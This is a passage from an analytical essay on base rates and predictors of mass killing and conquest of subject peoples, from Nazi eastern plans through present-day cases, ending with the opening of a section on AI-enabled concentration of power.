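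Heinemann rejects this defence. She describes the plan as a systematic programme and points out that Meyer inspected the trial settlements himself. The evidence supports her on the plan's aims. In every version, the planners assumed that Germans would own the land, that the Jews would be gone, and that racial examiners would decide who could stay and on what terms.

The methods were much less settled. The Security Office wanted to deport most of the population, and seven months later Meyer wanted to keep much of it as labour. The Eastern ministry had other aims, including winning Ukrainian support against Moscow. When Otto Bräutigam, one of its officials, read the army's economic directives in June 1941, he saw at once that they conflicted with those aims. No known order signed by Hitler adopts Meyer's plan. But this is weak evidence that he had not approved it, since in 1940 Himmler had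 told officials to follow a directive that they were not allowed to write down.

A victorious Germany might therefore have killed fewer people than Wetzel's figures imply if it had still needed workers. It might also have killed more, because in peacetime it would have had more trains and policemen and less need for local co-operation. The plans don't show which would have happened, but nothing in them suggests that any conquered people would have regained its independence.

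### Colonial models

Hitler often compared Eastern Europe with British India and spoke of treating Eastern Europeans like American Indians. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer argues that German colonial rule, above all the war against the Herero and Nama, broke the taboo on destroying whole peoples and made the Nazis' later crimes easier to imagine. The historians Robert Gerwarth and Stephan Malinowski reply that few of the men responsible for those crimes had served in the colonies. They add that Britain and France had longer histories of colonial violence but did not commit anything like the Holocaust.

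The Nazis also had models closer to home. During the First World War, when Germany occupied much of the Russian Empire's western borderlands, the liberal historian Friedrich Meinecke suggested pushing the Latvians into Russia and giving their land to German farmers. According to Heinemann and colleagues, planning on the scale of the Nazi plans had previously existed only for overseas colonies, and the Nazis applied it to Europe in a far more radical form.

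The colonial comparison works well for the Slavs, whom the planners regarded as backward occupants of land that Germans could use better, but poorly for the Jews. Colonial governments generally despised the people they ruled, whereas the Nazis imagined the Jews as a powerful worldwide enemy and hunted them even in cities where no German farmer wanted to live.

### What the planners wanted

The planners wanted many ordinary things for their own people. Their model villages would look like German villages from before 1850 but have electricity, telephones, lecture halls and swimming pools. Farmers were to earn a decent living without working very long hours or overworking their wives and children. Lawyers, architects and landscape designers worked on the plan, as did Walter Christaller, whose theory of how towns are spaced is still taught to geographers. Fanatics ran the government, but Heinemann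 argues that people did not have to be radical Nazis to join in. Many educated Germans already believed that the East needed German order and that some peoples were worth more than others, and the work also brought grants and promotion.

The people who already lived there would have had none of these benefits. By the Security Office's figures, at least four in five Poles would have lost their homes, and probably their lives. Those who remained would have worked for Germans, under German law, with hardly any schooling and no leaders. A few could have escaped this by becoming German, which meant giving up their names and their people. Germany killed about three million Polish Jews and perhaps two million other Poles, but most non-Jewish Poles survived the war with their language and church.

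They owed this to Germany's defeat. In late March 1945, when the Red Army had already taken nearly all the land in question, Meyer's office applied to the German Research Foundation for another 100,000 marks to continue its planning. The foundation approved the grant but could not pay it before Germany surrendered.

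## How often do states kill subject populations on a mass scale, and what predicts it?

Political scientists have tried to list every mass killing since the Second World War, because famous cases such as Nazi Germany can't show how often states kill the peoples they rule. They have also tried to work out how the countries where killing began differed from the rest.

### What the datasets count

About 1.4 per cent of countries see a new mass killing in an average year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). That is about two a year among the 168 countries the project covers. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) lists 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017, or nearly three a year. A 2024 version extends the data to 2022, according to Australian National University's *About the Targeted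 Mass Killing dataset*. An older list, in Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2003), has 37 genocides and "politicides", or attempts to destroy a political group, that began between 1955 and 1998.

| Dataset | Minimum deaths | Victims | Intent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Project | 1,000 within a year | Civilians of any group, including a class or the people of a district | Deliberate action, but not a wish to destroy the group |
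| Targeted Mass Killing | 25 in a year | A political, ethnic or religious group | To destroy the group or make it fear for its survival |
| Harff | None | An ethnic, religious or political group | A sustained policy to destroy the group at least in part |

The low threshold lets Butcher and colleagues include killings that stopped early, for instance because peacekeepers arrived. They treat 85 of their 201 episodes as genocides or politicides because each involved at least 1,000 deaths, together with public threats against the group or organized preparations to kill its members.

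How each dataset treats indirect deaths matters more for subject peoples. The Early Warning Project includes many of these deaths, while Butcher and colleagues count only direct killing. Most of the Chechens who died after the deportation of 1944 would therefore count under the first definition but not the second.

The lists can also differ on the same war. Harff treats the whole of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as one politicide with 400,000 to 600,000 victims. Butcher and colleagues found only two massacres in that war that met their criteria, both in 1965. The two newer datasets also include killings by rebels and militias, so the yearly rate for governments alone must be lower than 1.4 per cent.

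### From one year to fifty

An annual risk of 1.4 per cent accumulates over time. If every country faced that risk every year, and the years were independent, each would have a 98.6 per cent chance of avoiding a new mass killing in any one year. Its chance of avoiding one for fifty years would be 0.986 to the power of 50, or about 49 per cent, which leaves about a 51 per cent chance of at least one new mass killing in that time.

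This is misleading because a few countries carry most of the risk. Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 have a yearly risk of 5 per cent and 80 have a risk of 0.5 per cent. The average is still 1.4 per cent, and we should still expect about 70 new mass killings in fifty years. But each high-risk country has a 92 per cent chance of at least one, and each of the others has a 22 per cent chance. About 36 countries would be affected, instead of 51, because more of the killings would happen in the same countries.

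A country's risk isn't independent from one year to the next either. A coup or a civil war can raise it for years afterwards, and a country can also become safer. The 51 per cent figure therefore describes hardly any country, and it isn't the risk to a particular people within one.

### Why some upheavals end in mass murder

All but one of Harff's 37 cases began during or just after a civil war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. She counts the exception, in Syria, as a revolutionary war too small for the dataset. Yet most upheavals do not lead to genocide. To find conditions that distinguished those that did, Harff compared 35 upheavals that involved a genocide or politicide with 91 that did not, as medical researchers often compare patients with similar people who did not fall ill. All 126 upheavals began between 1955 and 1997.

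Harff identified six risk factors for genocide in countries in upheaval. The most important for the cases in earlier sections is what she calls an exclusionary ideology, a belief that an overriding purpose justifies persecuting or eliminating a category of people. A country in upheaval with none of the six factors had a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide. The chance rose to about 9 per cent if the country was an autocracy, and to 90 per cent if it had all six factors. In 2001 only Iraq had all six.

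Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and 66 of the 91 other upheavals. Its 25 false alarms nearly equaled its 26 correct warnings. The nine genocides it missed include Chile in 1973 and Yugoslavia in 1992. Her definition of exclusionary ideology is broad enough to cover East Germany, Saudi Arabia and South Korea under military rule, none of which appears on her list of genocides.

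Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, found a more serious flaw in the timing of the data. Harff had used data from the year before the killing began for upheavals that led to genocide, but from around the start of the upheaval for the others. A forecaster can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which year comes before a genocide. Readers could also mistake the results for yearly risks. Genocide began in 28 per cent of the upheavals but in fewer than 3.5 per cent of the years of upheaval, so reading the results this way would predict about eight times too many genocides a year.

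Hazlett repeated the analysis with data from the year before each upheaval. Two of the six factors stopped predicting anything.

| Risk factor | Odds of genocide in Harff's model | After Hazlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Severe upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.7 times higher | Still predictive, but weakly |
| An earlier genocide | 3.4 times | Not predictive |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |
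| Autocracy | 3.4 times | 5.8 times |
| Leaders mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 times | Not predictive |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 times | Still predictive |

Harff interprets foreign trade as a sign that leaders depend on other countries and have more to lose from their disapproval, so trade probably isn't protective in itself.

### Rebellion and the people who support it

Many governments kill civilians because they are struggling to defeat an enemy that depends on those civilians. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. It was much more likely still when local people actively supported the guerrillas or the guerrillas were a major military threat.

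The title comes from Mao Zedong, who compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in. In a passage quoted in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), Valentino explains that guerrillas can hide, but the villages that feed them can't. An army that fails to catch the guerrillas may try to "drain the sea" by attacking those villages. In Darfur, the Sudanese government did this cheaply by paying militias to attack the communities that supported the rebels. According to Hazlett, it gave militiamen weapons, salaries, land and life insurance for their families.

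Hazlett's own model uses the same reasoning and adds three warning signs to Harff's: an upheaval that starts with a war instead of a coup, a weak state, and a government that is neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. It fits the data considerably better than the corrected version of Harff's model, but with only 33 upheavals that led to genocide, a model with this many variables can easily fit coincidences rather than real patterns.

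Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, studied popular uprisings with the most ambitious aims, such as overthrowing the government or winning independence. Governments responded with mass killing to just under half of them. For a people that openly tries to end its subjection, the danger is far greater than one would infer from a yearly average of 1.4 per cent. But these rates don't show whether governments kill because rebels have chosen to fight, or rebels fight because the government was already killing.

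According to Kalyvas (2016), Valentino argues more broadly that small groups of leaders choose mass killing as a strategy and need little public support because most people stay passive. This describes the Qianlong emperor well, since he reprimanded generals for sparing Dzungars, but it is a poor fit for California, where vigilantes did much of the killing without waiting for orders.

### Does exclusion from power matter?

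It is not clear from the evidence that a people with no voice in government is more likely to be a victim of mass killing. Harff found that ethnic diversity had no effect on the risk of genocide. Discrimination against a minority was linked to genocide on its own, but added little once the other factors were in the model. Rule by an ethnic minority seemed to affect the risk, but this effect disappeared when Hazlett corrected the timing.

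Hazlett doesn't conclude that ethnicity is irrelevant. A country-wide measure can easily miss a conflict between the government and one small people, and many governments exclude minorities for generations without killing them. Exclusion may also lead to mass killing indirectly, by provoking rebellion. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found that ethnic groups without a share of central power are more likely to rebel, especially if they have recently lost it. A model that only compares countries already in upheaval would miss this effect.

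Butcher and colleagues compared all countries, including peaceful ones, from 1946 to 2016. Targeted mass killing was more likely to begin in countries with wars, coups and large populations, and less likely in richer ones. A successful coup roughly quadrupled the odds. In their estimates, the odds of killing by governments were about a quarter as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies, although they write that regime type made no significant difference to such killing. The odds of killing by rebels and other non-state groups were more than nine times as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies.

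### Foreign friends and enemies

These studies predict which countries are in danger, but not which peoples within them. Mylonas (2013) argues that the danger to a particular minority depends mainly on foreign policy, specifically on who supports the minority from abroad and whether the government is satisfied with its own place in the international order. Together, these two factors give four predictions.

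| Who supports the minority? | What does the government want? | Predicted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either | Assimilation |
| An ally | Either | Accommodation, which lets the group remain a recognized minority |
| An enemy | To keep things as they are | Assimilation, helped by moving settlers into the area |
| An enemy | To regain territory or otherwise change the status quo | Exclusion, which includes expulsion and killing |

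Mylonas tested the theory on the Balkans after the First World War, and it predicted 81 per cent of the cases correctly. Differences of language and religion, the size of the group and whether it had once been dominant were all worse predictors. In some of the cases the theory mispredicted, the government accommodated a minority temporarily but meant to assimilate it later. In others, the minority's foreign ally was too weak to insist on good treatment.

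Serbia's treatment of Albanians is useful evidence because its policy toward the same people changed repeatedly. The government excluded them from 1878 to 1915, tried to assimilate them from 1918, briefly accommodated them around 1924, and then returned to assimilation until 1941. Religion can't explain these changes, and Slav-speaking Muslims received the same treatment as Albanian-speaking ones.

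The theory also fits the Armenian genocide, since the Young Turks had just lost territory and saw the Armenians as allies of their enemy Russia. But it would have failed badly in Germany, where the Jews had no powerful foreign backers, though Nazi doctrine held that they did. A government's beliefs about foreign support can therefore matter more than the support itself.

Mylonas limits the theory to states that rule directly and want a single national identity, so it doesn't apply to the Mongols or to the Ottomans in their first centuries. "Exclusion" covers outcomes as different as a negotiated population exchange and a massacre, so the theory is better at predicting whom a government will target than whether they will survive.

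### Forecasting the next mass killing

Valentino built risk models for the US government before helping create a public version, the Early Warning Project, according to The Dartmouth's *Spotlight on the Early Warning Project* (2024). The project identifies the countries that today most resemble past countries in the year or two before a mass killing began. Its model uses more than thirty variables, including population, infant mortality, coups, battle deaths, bans on political parties and the share of people who face discrimination. It weights each one using data going back to 1960, adds up the weighted values for a country, and converts the total into a probability that a mass killing will begin there in the next two years. A statistical penalty reduces the weights of variables that add little, some to zero, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns.

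The researchers tested the model by fitting it to earlier years and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. About two in three new mass killings occurred in the thirty countries it ranked highest, whereas a random list of thirty would include fewer than one in five. But only about two mass killings begin each year, so in a typical year about 28 of the thirty countries will not have a new one, and about a third of new mass killings will begin in other countries.

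The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar first for 2025–26, followed by Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India's estimated risk of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 was 7.5 per cent, the highest of any country without one already under way. The estimate uses data from 2024, so it does not reflect events in 2025.

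Individual rankings can be unstable. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in the 2024–25 assessment, mainly because of small changes to the model, and a year later it was no longer in the top thirty.

Another system, VIEWS, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. According to ReliefWeb (2025), it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This is easier than what the Early Warning Project tries to do, which is predict killings that have not yet begun, because most big wars continue from one year to the next.

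The project's researchers warn that the variables are not necessarily causes. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular United Nations human rights protocol have a higher risk, but persuading a government to sign it might not reduce that risk. The project's forecasts exclude killing across borders, such as Russian attacks on civilians in Ukraine. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011), a separate study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that states that had signed treaties on the laws of war killed fewer civilians.

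### What a base rate for conquered peoples would need

None of these figures is the chance that a dominant power will destroy a particular people it rules. If a state governs ten subject peoples for fifty years and massacres one, the rate over that period is one in one by country but one in ten by people. Myanmar's estimated risk of 10.1 per cent in the 2024–25 assessment likewise combined the risks to every group in the country. It also left out the continuation of three mass killings already in progress, including those of the Rohingya and of minorities in the east.

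The datasets also include many victims who did not belong to subject peoples. Twelve of Harff's 37 cases were politicides in which she lists no communal victims, as in Chile and Argentina. But she left out killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola was still a Portuguese colony, and killings of the Aché people of Paraguay because private groups carried them out. A study of Tasmania or California that excluded killings by private groups would miss much of the violence.

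Harff cites the sociologist Helen Fein, who described two older types of genocide, one against peoples who resisted imperial rule and another against Indigenous peoples who resisted settlement. Almost no cases since 1955 fit either type, so the older types may have had different warning signs. Harff also points out that Australia and the United States had democratic institutions for their white majorities in the nineteenth century, when ideologies there justified destroying Indigenous peoples. *Civilized Barbarism* notes that most research on civilian deaths leaves out colonial wars. The standard list of wars, the Correlates of War, omits the conflict of the 1870s and 1880s in which settlers and native police nearly exterminated the Kalkadoon of Queensland.

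To calculate a proper rate, researchers would need to list every people that came under a dominant power in a given period. They would follow each one for the same length of time, perhaps fifty years after conquest, and apply the four tests to it separately. They would also need to measure possible causes before the outcome, to avoid the mistake that Hazlett found in Harff's study.

The smallest peoples would be the hardest to include. If a list had 400 peoples and 12 had been exterminated, the rate would be 3 per cent. If another 40 had been exterminated without leaving a record, the true rate would be 52 in 440, or almost 12 per cent. One ruler often decided the fate of many peoples, so researchers also could not treat every case as independent. A hundred towns and tribes that submitted to Chinggis Khan would provide much less evidence about dominant powers in general than a hundred peoples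 under a hundred different rulers.

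## Have dominant powers grown more restrained toward the weak since 1945?

Genocides by empires and settlers have become rare since 1955, probably in part because the overseas empires broke up. By the United Nations' count, some 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that did not govern themselves in 1945, compared with fewer than two million today. But many peoples still live in states they never chose to join, and some have been treated as badly as any colonized people.

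### The case for restraint

Decolonization was partly restraint and partly defeat. Britain left India in 1947 without a war, but France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, and Portugal fought in Africa until its own army overthrew the government in 1974. Two world wars had weakened the colonial powers, and the people they ruled had better weapons and organization than their grandparents had. The stronger evidence of restraint is that no western European power has since tried to annex a lost colony, although several could easily have defeated one.

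States also take over other states less often than they once did. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines "state death" as a state's loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as now. Such deaths became rare after 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out within seven months.

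International law changed too, with less obvious effect. The Genocide Convention dates from 1948, but no international court convicted anyone of genocide until 1998, four years after Rwanda's government organized the murder of at least half a million Tutsi. That record makes it hard to believe the Convention has deterred much.

Some Indigenous peoples have recovered land. In 1992, in a case named after the Torres Strait Islander Eddie Mabo, Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine that the continent had belonged to nobody when the British arrived. Indigenous Australians have since won some form of legal right over roughly half of it, mostly in remote areas. In 2007 the UN General Assembly declared, by 144 votes to 4, that Indigenous peoples have rights to their traditional lands. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against, but all four later reversed their position.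 Political power has been harder to win. In 2023 about 60 per cent of Australian voters rejected a proposal to create an Indigenous body that could only have advised parliament.

### Peoples left alone

India claims North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and could occupy it in a day. The islanders, perhaps 50 to 200 hunter-gatherers whom outsiders call the Sentinelese, are armed with bows and spears. Officials once tried to win them over with coconuts and other gifts, but gave up in the 1990s, partly because contact had brought epidemics to neighbouring peoples. Indian law now forbids anyone to approach the island. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. Police arrested the men who had taken Chau there but took no action against the Sentinelese. The Sentinelese pass all four tests, and no people in the earlier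 sections did so under a power so much stronger than they were.

Brazil's Indigenous agency, Funai, spent decades attracting isolated groups with gifts and settling them, and epidemics usually followed. The Panará, who had numbered several hundred, were down to 79 two years after their first peaceful contact in 1973. In 1987 Funai reversed its policy, and its agents now try to keep outsiders away and make contact only in an emergency. For 26 years they watched over a man whose name no outsider ever learned. He lived alone in a patch of forest in Rondônia, the last survivor of a people whom ranchers' gunmen had probably killed. He fired arrows at anyone who came too close, and died in his hammock in 2022.

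### Has violence been falling for centuries?

The psychologist Steven Pinker sees such restraint as part of a much longer trend. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that most kinds of violence have declined relative to population, and that wars between great powers and between developed countries have almost ceased since 1945, a change known as the Long Peace. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he explains that he measures atrocities as a share of the world's population at the time. By that measure, at least nine atrocities before the twentieth century, including the Mongol conquests and the annihilation of the American Indians, may have been worse than the Second World War.

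This comparison depends on some very poor numbers. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, list 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, when the world had about 240 million people. Scaled to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, that is about 390 million deaths, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War scaled the same way. But the true figure for An Lushan could be a tenth as large, or 39 million after scaling, because the old estimate relied on tax registers, and the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors as well as taxpayers. Historians also combine about a century of separate campaigns under the name "Mongol conquests", which makes medieval wars look larger than modern ones.

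Cirillo and Taleb's main objection is that the Long Peace since 1945 could be luck. In their data on 565 conflicts over two thousand years, a few enormous wars account for much of the killing. Wars with more than five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of going any given sixty years without one is about 52 per cent, so a quiet period of that length is very weak evidence that they have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb describe their results in the abstract as "at variance" with the Long Peace, but in the text they conclude more cautiously that the data support neither side.

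Pinker's *Fooled by Belligerence* had already answered an earlier essay by Taleb. Pinker wrote that he was describing the past and had repeatedly said that great wars could still happen. He also had evidence besides the absence of a world war. Conscription and military spending had fallen relative to populations and economies, conquest had almost disappeared, and developed countries had stopped planning wars against each other. This is a good reply, because luck alone would not make France stop preparing to fight Germany.

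The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the claim on wars since 1815. According to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he found that the median rate at which states started conflicts, excluding the world wars, quadrupled by the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. He found no significant change in how deadly wars were. In Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculates that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity. The economist Michael Spagat accepts the finding about how often conflicts start but not the one about their deadliness. He objects that Braumoeller failed to show that wars before and after 1945 followed different patterns, then treated the patterns as identical without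 discussing several studies that found a break around 1950.

This dispute is only loosely connected to the treatment of subject peoples. A war requires two sides that can fight, so a people too weak to resist can lose its land, schools and leaders with few battle deaths. Great powers could also keep the peace with one another by letting each do as it likes at home.

### The rule against conquest

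Zacher (2001) found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* that states had become much less likely to change borders by force over the previous half-century. Fazal attributes this to a norm, a shared standard of acceptable behaviour. The United States wrote it into the UN Charter and wanted to enforce it, and newly independent states adopted it for their own safety.

Using fuller data on attempted conquests, the political scientist Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, a government that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area with few people and no garrison, and gambles that the owner won't fight for it. Such seizures have not declined.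 Altman infers that governments are avoiding war and have no particular objection to taking land. His finding is still moderately good news for the weak, since seizing thinly populated land creates few new subjects.

The norm also did little for peoples whose states lacked recognition. China took control of Tibet in 1950–51, when hardly any government recognized Tibet as independent. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, nine days after the territory declared independence from Portugal. East Timor's truth commission later estimated that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths from killing, hunger and illness, in a country of roughly 650,000. But these cases may not be typical. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) examined the developing world alone and found that recognized states there were no safer after 1945 than before. Instead, "territorial contenders",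 which held territory without being recognized states, became safer, although the norm should have protected recognized states more.

Secure borders can harm the people inside them. Fazal cites research by Boaz Atzili on weak states such as Zaire, whose dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could spend his time enriching himself because no neighbour was likely to annex his country. A ruler who does not need to fear invasion also has less reason to keep his minorities loyal.

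### Who killed civilians in 2025?

One-sided violence killed 76,500 people in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024 and the most since the Rwandan genocide in 1994, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), an annual report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines one-sided violence as a government or organized group using armed force against civilians and killing at least 25 of them in a year. The definition excludes killings in custody.

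Rustad reports that governments committed almost 5,900 of these killings, about 8 per cent. Tanzania's government killed many protesters after the October election, and Syria's carried out massacres on the coast and in the south, according to an interview with Pettersson in KETR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (2026). Other armed groups committed the remaining 70,600 or so killings.

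Most of them died in El Fasher, the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, captured the city in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. WGCU (2026) reports that the RSF killed more than 60,000 people in a few days and attributes this figure to the UN. Associated Press' *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) also cites the UN, but for a figure a tenth as large. The lower figure is a minimum for three days, so both could be correct. If the higher figure is right, about 16,500 of the deaths occurred elsewhere, not far above the total for 2024, and governments caused more than a third of those. ACLED, a rival monitor that recorded far fewer deaths by the RSF, attributes 59 per cent of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state groups and mobs, which leaves up to 41 per cent for governments.

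"Non-state" is also a misleading description of the RSF. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Sudan*, it grew out of the Janjaweed, the militia that President Omar al-Bashir funded to fight in Darfur from 2003. By late 2025 the RSF held nearly all of Darfur and had declared its own government, so to the people of El Fasher it was a dominant power. UCDP defines a government as whoever controls the capital, so it counts the RSF as a non-state group.

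The figure for governments leaves out much of what they do to subject peoples. It excludes most deaths in Gaza, because UCDP classes them as part of a conflict between armed parties. PRIO reports that UCDP recorded roughly 14,000 deaths in Israel and the Palestinian territories between January and October 2025. The figure also excludes deaths in prison camps.

### Present-day cases

**The Rohingya.** In a 2026 judgment reported by ABC News, the International Court of Justice found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar had told the court that its army was fighting terrorists who attacked police posts in August 2017. By the time of the judgment, the government had lost most of the Rohingya's home region to the Arakan Army, a rebel force drawn from the Buddhist majority there. Rohingya survivors accuse the Arakan Army of massacres too, which it denies.

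In 2004 the US government called the killing in Darfur genocide. A UN commission reported the following year that Sudan's government had no policy of genocide but that crimes against humanity had probably occurred. Sudan blamed rebels and tribal feuds, and claimed that only about 10,000 people had died. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the death toll at more than 200,000 for the first two years. International IDEA's *Sudan* (2025) describes systematic killing of non-Arab civilians in El Fasher, where UN investigators found "the hallmarks of genocide", according to CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*. The leader of the Rapid Support Forces admitted that his men had committed abuses and promised an investigation, while one of his commanders called the reports exaggerated.

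**Uyghurs and Tibetans.** From 2017 China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and births there fell by nearly half in two years. The US government called this genocide in January 2021. An unofficial tribunal in London did the same that December, on the ground that officials were preventing births. The UN human rights office said China may have committed crimes against humanity but did not use the word genocide. China says the camps were vocational schools to combat extremism and that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019. In a 1951 agreement, China promised to leave Tibet's political system and the Dalai Lama's position unchanged. The agreement lasted eight years, about as long as the Treaty of Granada. UN experts estimate that about a million Tibetan children now attend state boarding schools that teach mainly in Chinese. China says attendance is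 voluntary.

Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025. It has replaced Ukrainian schooling with Russian there and pressed residents to take Russian passports. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children. Ukraine has identified more than 19,000 deported children, and Russia says it moved them out of danger. Ukraine's parliament has accused Russia of genocide, which Russia denies.

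Azerbaijan blockaded the Armenian enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh for nine months and captured it in September 2023. More than 100,000 people, nearly all the Armenians there, fled within about a week. Luis Moreno Ocampo, a former prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had called the blockade genocide, but no court has ruled that it was. Azerbaijan replied that the road into the enclave was open, and later said that the Armenians had left by choice and could have stayed as citizens. Other governments recognized the territory as Azerbaijan's, so the norm against conquest did not protect its people.

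**Gaza.** After Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, Israel's campaign in Gaza had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians by late 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate fighters from civilians. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed genocide. Israel called the report false and said it was defending itself against Hamas, which it accused of hiding among civilians. South Africa's genocide case against Israel was still before the International Court of Justice in 2026.

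| People, late 2025 | Lives | Land or homes | Religion, language and law | A say in their future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinelese | Kept | Kept | Kept | Full: they refuse contact and India accepts this |
| Rohingya | About 10,000 killed in 2017, and more since | Most live in camps in Bangladesh | Islam and language kept; most lack citizenship | None |
| Non-Arab peoples of Darfur | Hundreds of thousands dead since 2003 | Millions driven out | Mostly kept where communities survive | Almost none under the RSF |
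| Uyghurs | Mostly kept, but far fewer births | Mostly kept, apart from detainees and people sent away to work | Many mosques closed or demolished; schooling in Chinese | None |
| Tibetans | Mostly kept in recent decades | Mostly kept, though officials resettled many herders | Monasteries under state control; schooling mainly in Chinese | None |
| Ukrainians under occupation | Thousands of civilians dead | Many fled, and officials seize empty homes | Ukrainian schooling suppressed | None that Russia does not control |
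| Karabakh Armenians | Mostly kept | Lost | Kept in Armenia | None in Karabakh |
| Palestinians in Gaza | More than 70,000 dead | Most homes damaged or destroyed | Kept, though many mosques and schools are in ruins | Almost none |

Powerful states have therefore become more restrained about annexing other states and holding overseas colonies. There is much less evidence that they have become more restrained toward peoples inside their own borders or in disputed territories.

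### Would restraint survive a shift in power?

If norms explain the restraint, it could outlast the countries that first enforced it. Kenya's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in 2022 that African states had agreed to "settle for the borders that we inherited", although those borders did not satisfy them. Few of these states could have had much fear of American punishment for a small border war. But Fazal thinks norms need enforcement, and warns that the weak response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 probably encouraged Putin to go further. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) traces the restraint to a broader belief that war itself is illegitimate. That belief would better explain why governments seize land quickly and then try to avoid fighting over it.

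Nuclear weapons protect the countries that have them, and some of their allies. Pinker doubts that they explain the Long Peace, since countries without them have also avoided war. Canada and Spain, for example, did not go to war over their fishing dispute. If he is wrong and deterrence is the main cause, the spread of nuclear weapons would protect more countries from conquest but would not make minorities inside them any safer. Nuclear weapons can also shield a conqueror. No outside army has fought Russia to defend Ukraine, as a coalition fought Iraq over Kuwait.

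American power explains the liberation of Kuwait in 1991 well. Braumoeller thinks an international order like the one the United States built mostly keeps peace among its own members and makes war with rival orders more likely. On this view, peoples outside the order never had much protection, and those inside could lose theirs if American policy changed. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally. Pettersson says that the recent rise in wars between states could be a sign that the United States no longer acts as the world's police, but that the cause can't be identified from the data.

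Trade gives a rich country access to what it once had to conquer. If this is why conquest declined, tariffs and export bans could bring it back, even if military power did not change. But trade did not protect the weak in the nineteenth century. Fazal finds that African and Asian states with commercial treaties but no embassies from the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than states with fuller diplomatic ties.

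Land has also lost some of its value, because modern economies depend more on skills and machines than on acreage. That helps explain why Britain doesn't want Kenya back. It doesn't explain the small seizures, which often have more to do with officers' careers than with the land's value, according to *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022). This explanation predicts restraint where a people's land is of little use to anyone else and danger where it is valuable. India gives up almost nothing by leaving North Sentinel alone. In Brazil, the territory of the Yanomami, which also shelters isolated groups, contains gold. By 2022, under a president who wanted to open Indigenous land to mining, about 20,000 illegal miners had moved in. His successor sent soldiers and police to remove them in 2023.

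## What does this record suggest about futures in which some people hold overwhelming power?

Even the most powerful rulers in history depended on other people. Stalin needed soldiers to empty the Chechen villages, and Qianlong needed generals, some of whom he reprimanded for sparing Dzungars. Some writers on artificial intelligence think this could change. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, whoever controlled the best ones might rule without anybody's co-operation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) points out that small groups could rarely do great harm in the past unless they controlled a state, and that AI could remove this limit. Nobody has held such power, so these writers look to past conquests for evidence of what its holders might do.

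### Conquests by small groups

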